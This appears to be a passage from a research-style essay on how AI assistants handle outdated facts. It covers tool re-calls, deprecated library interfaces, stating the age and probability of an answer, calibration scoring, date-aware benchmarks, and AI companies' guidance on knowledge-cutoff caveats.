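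The score also treats an unnecessary call and a stale answer as equally bad. Suppose each call carries a penalty of 1 and each stale answer a penalty of 20, and the old result is stale in half of the 1,112 cases where people wanted a new call and in none of the others. Always calling the tool would give a total penalty of 3,016 and never calling it would give 11,120, yet both policies score 50%. But an extra call can sometimes do harm, because some TicToc scenarios let the assistant make bookings, and repeating a successful request could book the same thing twice.

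Human judgments are still useful where nobody knows how often a value changes, and they show what users are likely to find annoying or careless. Researchers could test whether an agent's checks are worthwhile by recording whether each value had changed and assigning a penalty to each kind of error.

### Tests of newer models

The models named in TicToc's results date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests of 2026 models mostly measure related skills. In *Words to World* (2026), agents had to schedule actions and confirm their effects in environments that kept changing. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 tasks. OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of the two models tested. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to overestimate how long their own tasks would take, and that giving them more information didn't reliably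 improve their estimates. Neither result shows how often these models reuse a stale value.

*EnvOS* (2026) comes closer to that question. It changes a value only after the agent has read it, then tests whether showing the current value at the final review stage prevents the mistake. It also cites a test on 100 browser tasks with changing content, in which telling agents more about what had happened between their steps raised scores by 17 to 48 points. If the software around an agent can show it the current value before it commits to an action, the agent doesn't need to judge as accurately how old its earlier reading is.

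### Outdated library interfaces

For software libraries, the version matters rather than the date. When developers replace a function in a library, they often mark the old one as deprecated, meaning that it still works but they discourage its use and may remove it later. A function call written in 2021 can be wrong in a project that uses the latest version but still right in one that uses the 2021 version.

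Models often use outdated functions. In one test in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), 30.5% of a baseline's programs worked when deprecated functions were allowed, but only 22.0% when they were not, so more than a quarter of the working programs depended on deprecated functions. A method called Memory scored higher on both measures, at 74.4% and 45.1%, but a larger share of its working programs, about 39%, depended on deprecated functions.

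*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reviews earlier studies. One found that models suggest deprecated functions mainly because their training data is old. In another, GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 Python problems that specified a library version, even with ten attempts at each. Specifying the version is not enough if the model doesn't know that version's interface.

Documentation can supply information the model lacks. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) cites a test on eight libraries in which retrieving documentation for the right version improved code completion, and *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) cites similar evidence that structured descriptions of the interface help. The documentation has to match the installed version, though, because a manual for a newer or older version can mislead the agent.

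Most of these studies test models that complete code, whereas an agent can also look up the installed version and run what it has written. Looking up the version takes almost no effort and leaves little doubt about which one is installed, so under the decision rule it is worth doing every time. If the library no longer has a function, running the code usually produces an error at once, so the agent loses little by running it before reading the documentation.

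Running the code is less helpful when a function still exists but now behaves differently. The program may finish without an error but give a wrong result, which the agent will notice only if a test covers it. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* includes such functions in VersionExec, a benchmark that runs programs under both old and new library versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* examines another problem, that models can choose a version with a known security flaw. The code may still pass every test, so the agent has to look up the version in a current list of vulnerabilities. The possible loss is usually large enough to justify the check.

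## Telling people how old an answer is

A user who asks an assistant for the name of Tarnbridge's mayor may also need to know when the answer was true, when someone last checked it, and how likely it is to have changed since.

### Three forms of one answer

Suppose the user asks in June 2026. The assistant's newest evidence is a page that Tarnbridge council updated in December 2024, which is also when the model's training data ends. The assistant could answer in any of these forms:

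| Form | Answer | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "The mayor of Tarnbridge is Paul Lind." | Use the name or look it up, with nothing to help them choose |
| With a general cutoff warning | "The mayor of Tarnbridge is Paul Lind. My training data ends in December 2024, so this may be out of date." | Tell that the model has learned nothing later, but not how much that matters for a mayor |
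| With all three details | "Paul Lind became mayor of Tarnbridge in May 2023. The council's website still named him in December 2024. Mayors stay for about four years on average, so there is roughly a 70% chance that he is still in office." | Weigh the risk against the purpose, and compare the dates with what they already know |

The 70% comes from the constant-rate model, which gives 69% after 18 months. A user who sees that figure can decide that the name is good enough for casual conversation but needs checking before it goes in an important letter.

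The dates also help users who know something the assistant doesn't. A resident who remembers a local election in May 2025 can see that the council page is older than the election, and should check the name however high the percentage is.

None of the three details is enough alone. A share price checked ten minutes ago has very probably changed, but the site of the Woodstock festival is the same no matter how long ago someone looked it up. If the assistant says only "70%", the resident can't tell whether it has taken the election into account.

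The date of the last check can also mislead if an agent only reread an old page that day. The useful date is the latest one on which the evidence shows the statement to be true.

"As of" wording has a different weakness. "As of December 2024, the mayor was Paul Lind" stays true even if Lind resigned in 2025. An assistant can therefore make every answer accurate by adding a date, but a user who asked who the mayor is now still won't know.

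### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability once the outcome is known. An assistant that gives a probability q that a statement still holds scores (1 − q)² if the statement holds and q² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a share p of all statements of a certain kind and age still hold. The expected score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

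The assistant can't reduce the first term if all it knows is the statement's kind and age. The second term is a penalty for giving a probability other than p. With p at 0.69, the expected scores are:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 69% | 0.214 |
| 90% | 0.258 |
| 100% | 0.310 |

An assistant does best by stating the true share, and claiming 90% is slightly worse than calling it a coin toss.

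An assistant's confidence can be right on average but wrong for both newer and older facts. Suppose half of its facts about office-holders are six months old and half are three years old. In the constant-rate model, 88% of the newer facts and 47% of the older ones still hold. If the assistant gives the average, 68%, for all of them, its confidence is about 20 points too low for the newer facts and 20 points too high for the older ones. Its expected Brier score is 0.219, worse than the 0.176 it would get by giving each group its own probability.

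More specific knowledge lowers the score further. Suppose each mayor serves a single fixed four-year term. After 18 months, an average of 62.5% are still in office, and an assistant that gives that figure for every town scores 0.234. An assistant that knew when each term began could answer 0% or 100% and score zero.

### Calibration by age of fact

To measure this kind of calibration in a real model, researchers would group its answers by the age of the evidence and compare the model's confidence in each group with the share of answers that are still true. Zhang and Choi's experiment with predicted durations is close to this test, but it covers only one three-year gap, so it can't show how confidence should fall from one year to the next.

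One of Zhang and Choi's comparisons shows why accuracy and calibration need separate scores. Giving the retrieval system newer documents made more of its answers correct, but keeping the old documents and adjusting the confidence gave better calibration on every measure. A user would want both, since newer documents reduce the number of stale answers and the adjustment helps identify those that remain.

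They also found that a model that predicted a single duration did better on the duration test, but one that spread its probability over several ranges, such as months or years, gave better calibration when they used it to adjust confidence. They suggest that the second model did better because it could hedge. To estimate the chance that a mayor is still in office after three years, a system needs the whole range of possible terms, and a single best guess of four years leaves most of that out.

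Calibration research can easily miss the problem if it uses only facts that don't change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which studies the confidence that models state in words, excludes claims whose truth changes over time. A model could do well on such a test and still state far too much confidence in a three-year-old fact about who holds an office.

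### Scoring the date in an answer

An assistant that gives dates can get the name right and the date wrong, and a test that checks only the name won't detect the error. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TDBench, a benchmark that checks both the name and the date. It generates questions from databases whose rows have start and end dates, such as lists of national leaders. In one example, a model correctly names the king of Sweden but gives the wrong start date for his reign.

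The researchers asked eight models about current facts and told them to include the dates they had relied on. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Subject | Answer correct | Answer and date correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics, such as countries and athletes | 56.9 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| Same-sex marriage laws | 83.5 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| Carbon taxes | 48.2 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
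| UNESCO heritage | 60.7 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Netflix shows | 28.6 | 22.4 | 6.2 |

On the Wikipedia topics, 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong or missing date (21.7 of 56.9). On the marriage laws, just over half did. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers on the Wikipedia topics, at 73.9% compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama came first when the date also had to be right, by 56.7% to 48.8%.

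These models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some of the gap may also come from grading errors, since the language model that judged the dates was right in 91.1% of the cases that people checked.

TDBench tests only one of the three details a user may need. For a current fact, it grades the date when the fact became true. Kim and colleagues have the judge ignore phrases such as "As of 2025" because they aren't part of the reasoning being tested. A model could therefore get full marks even if its answer doesn't show that its evidence was two years old.

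Sobhani and colleagues, who tested models on customs rules from Bangladesh, combine the answer and the date into one score. When the correct answer contains a single date, a response with the wrong date scores zero, even if the rest is right. A response with the right date but the wrong content scores one half. "Paul Lind, since May 2022" would score zero because the date is wrong, while "Ines Varga, since May 2023" would score one half despite naming the wrong mayor. This scoring makes more sense for customs rules than for office-holders, because the date identifies which version of a customs rule applies.

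How precise a date needs to be depends on the question. Sobhani and colleagues require only the right year for questions such as "What was the rate three years later?", but they require the exact day for gaps of up to three months. Assistants could use a similar rule. Saying that a mayor has held office "since 2023" is enough for most questions, but someone checking which mayor signed a contract in May 2023 needs the day the mayor took office.

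### Date labels and readers

Some websites have labelled old information for years. Wikipedia's editors write "as of" before figures that will change. A template for the phrase adds the article to a list of pages with potentially dated statements, so that other editors can find and update them. In 2019 the *Guardian* began to display the age of older articles prominently, in years. In 2020 Facebook began warning users who were about to share a news article more than 90 days old.

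These organisations evidently expect the labels to help readers, but their using the labels doesn't prove that readers benefit. Wikipedia's template would be useful even if no reader noticed the words "as of", because it also helps editors find statements to update.

To test the effect on readers, researchers could show people the same answers in the bare, general and detailed forms, make some of the answers outdated, and record which ones people believe, share or look up. The most important result would be how differently people treat outdated and current answers. A label that leads people to check 60% of the outdated answers and 10% of the current ones has helped them decide which to check. If they check 60% of both, the label has only made them more suspicious.

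"Roughly a 70% chance" would need to be tested against "probably still in office" before percentages go in every answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that users may trust a precise number too much, even if the numbers are well calibrated on average. The warning is about a possible effect, not a measured one.

### What AI companies tell their models

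Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, though Willison (2026) points out that it doesn't publish those for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model the current date and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of the end of May 2026. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone today.

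For questions about current office-holders, the model should give the latest information it has, say it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If it can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from 1 September, contains similar instructions and also tells the model to point out any name, figure or web address it can't verify.

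The word "reliable" matters because a model may have seen a fact in training without being able to recall it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models verify citations, notes that Anthropic gives this date separately from the training data cutoff. In that test, Qwen3 235B had the latest cutoff of any non-Anthropic model but was among the worst at checking recent papers from memory. A cutoff warning based on the last date in the training data can therefore make a model seem more current than it is.

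Two of Anthropic's instructions are hard to reconcile. The model should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but it should also warn users wherever newer information could have replaced what it knows. The second instruction could apply to almost any fact about people, prices or software. Anthropic also asks for brief caveats, which limits the warnings' length but not their frequency.

For some facts, Anthropic puts the newer information in the prompt. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that the company suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic tells the model that this notice is its only source for these events and that things may have changed since. This resembles the detailed form of the mayor answer, but without the probability. Anthropic also instructs the model to recommend the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead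 of NEDA's, which no longer operates. A general warning would be a poor substitute, because someone in distress may not try a second number.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could do more harm. This is close to the rule for when an agent should check a stored fact. It listed outdated information as one cause of uncertainty and suggested phrases such as "If my information is up to date". It also advised against percentages unless the user or developer asked for them, which would normally rule out the 70% in the mayor answer.

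One example in the guidance concerns the population of Paraguay. The good answer comes from a web search and gives an estimate, rounded here to 6.97 million, "as of January 8, 2025". The bad answer says that the population is "currently" 6,109,644, according to the 2022 census. The word "currently" is the mistake, since "The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people" would have been properly dated and still usable in ten years. The good answer should also have rounded its estimate, which it gives to the last person, because the same guidance recommends rounding uncertain numbers.

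OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. The Brier score produces the same order if "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 60% and declining to answer counts as 50%:

| Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 0.01 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.16 |
| No answer | 0.25 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 0.36 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0.81 |

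A test that counts only correct answers treats declining to answer the same as giving a confident wrong answer. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version that had received further training. The original model declined nearly every question about events in 2025 and answered the remaining 15 incorrectly. The further-trained version scored zero on 81.4% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and got full marks on 7.9%. It has the higher score, but if most of its zeros were confident wrong answers, the original model would be safer to use.

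OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least three times since October 2025, so these examples may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a new section in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 drops much of the detailed style guidance but still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

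Anthropic's prompts and OpenAI's 2025 guidance both make warnings depend on the situation instead of requiring one in every answer. Neither has a general rule that the model should give the date of its evidence for a fact that may have changed.

### Whether to warn every time

Putting the same warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are stale. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are stale. If every answer has the warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being stale. If the assistant instead warns about 80% of its stale answers and 10% of its current ones, that chance is 47% for an answer with a warning and 2.4% for one without.

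The difference affects what users should do. If checking an answer costs 1 and relying on a stale one costs 5, the total cost for 100 answers would be:

| Policy | Checks | Stale answers used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Check every answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Check only answers with a selective warning | 17 | 2 | 27 |

With a blanket warning, the user can only check everything or nothing, and checking nothing takes less effort. The user can therefore sensibly ignore the warning, but will still act on ten stale answers.

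OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe a model update that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. This shows that the caveats annoyed people, but not that people ignored them. Some of those people may still have checked answers more often.

The case for frequent warnings is stronger when the assistant can't tell which answers are stale. If it warns about only 15% of its stale answers and 10% of its current ones, an answer with a warning has a 14% chance of being stale, and one without has a 9.5% chance. The risk is similar either way, but users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. Hossain and colleagues' detector did little better than chance at recognising conflicts between old and new facts, which suggests that this is a real problem. People who have never heard of a training cutoff also learn something from a general warning when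 they first see it, but not after seeing it many times. A permanent notice in the app can inform them instead, and ChatGPT already has one that asks users to check important facts.

However, an assistant can warn selectively without detecting individual stale answers. It can go by the kind of fact, since mayors change more often than the sites of past festivals. If it can search, it should usually look up the mayor itself instead of asking the user to. When it has dated evidence, it can give the date, which remains informative however often users see one because it differs from answer to answer. A model that answers from its weights seldom has a date for an individual fact, so it can usually offer only its cutoff and a warning that this kind of fact changes.
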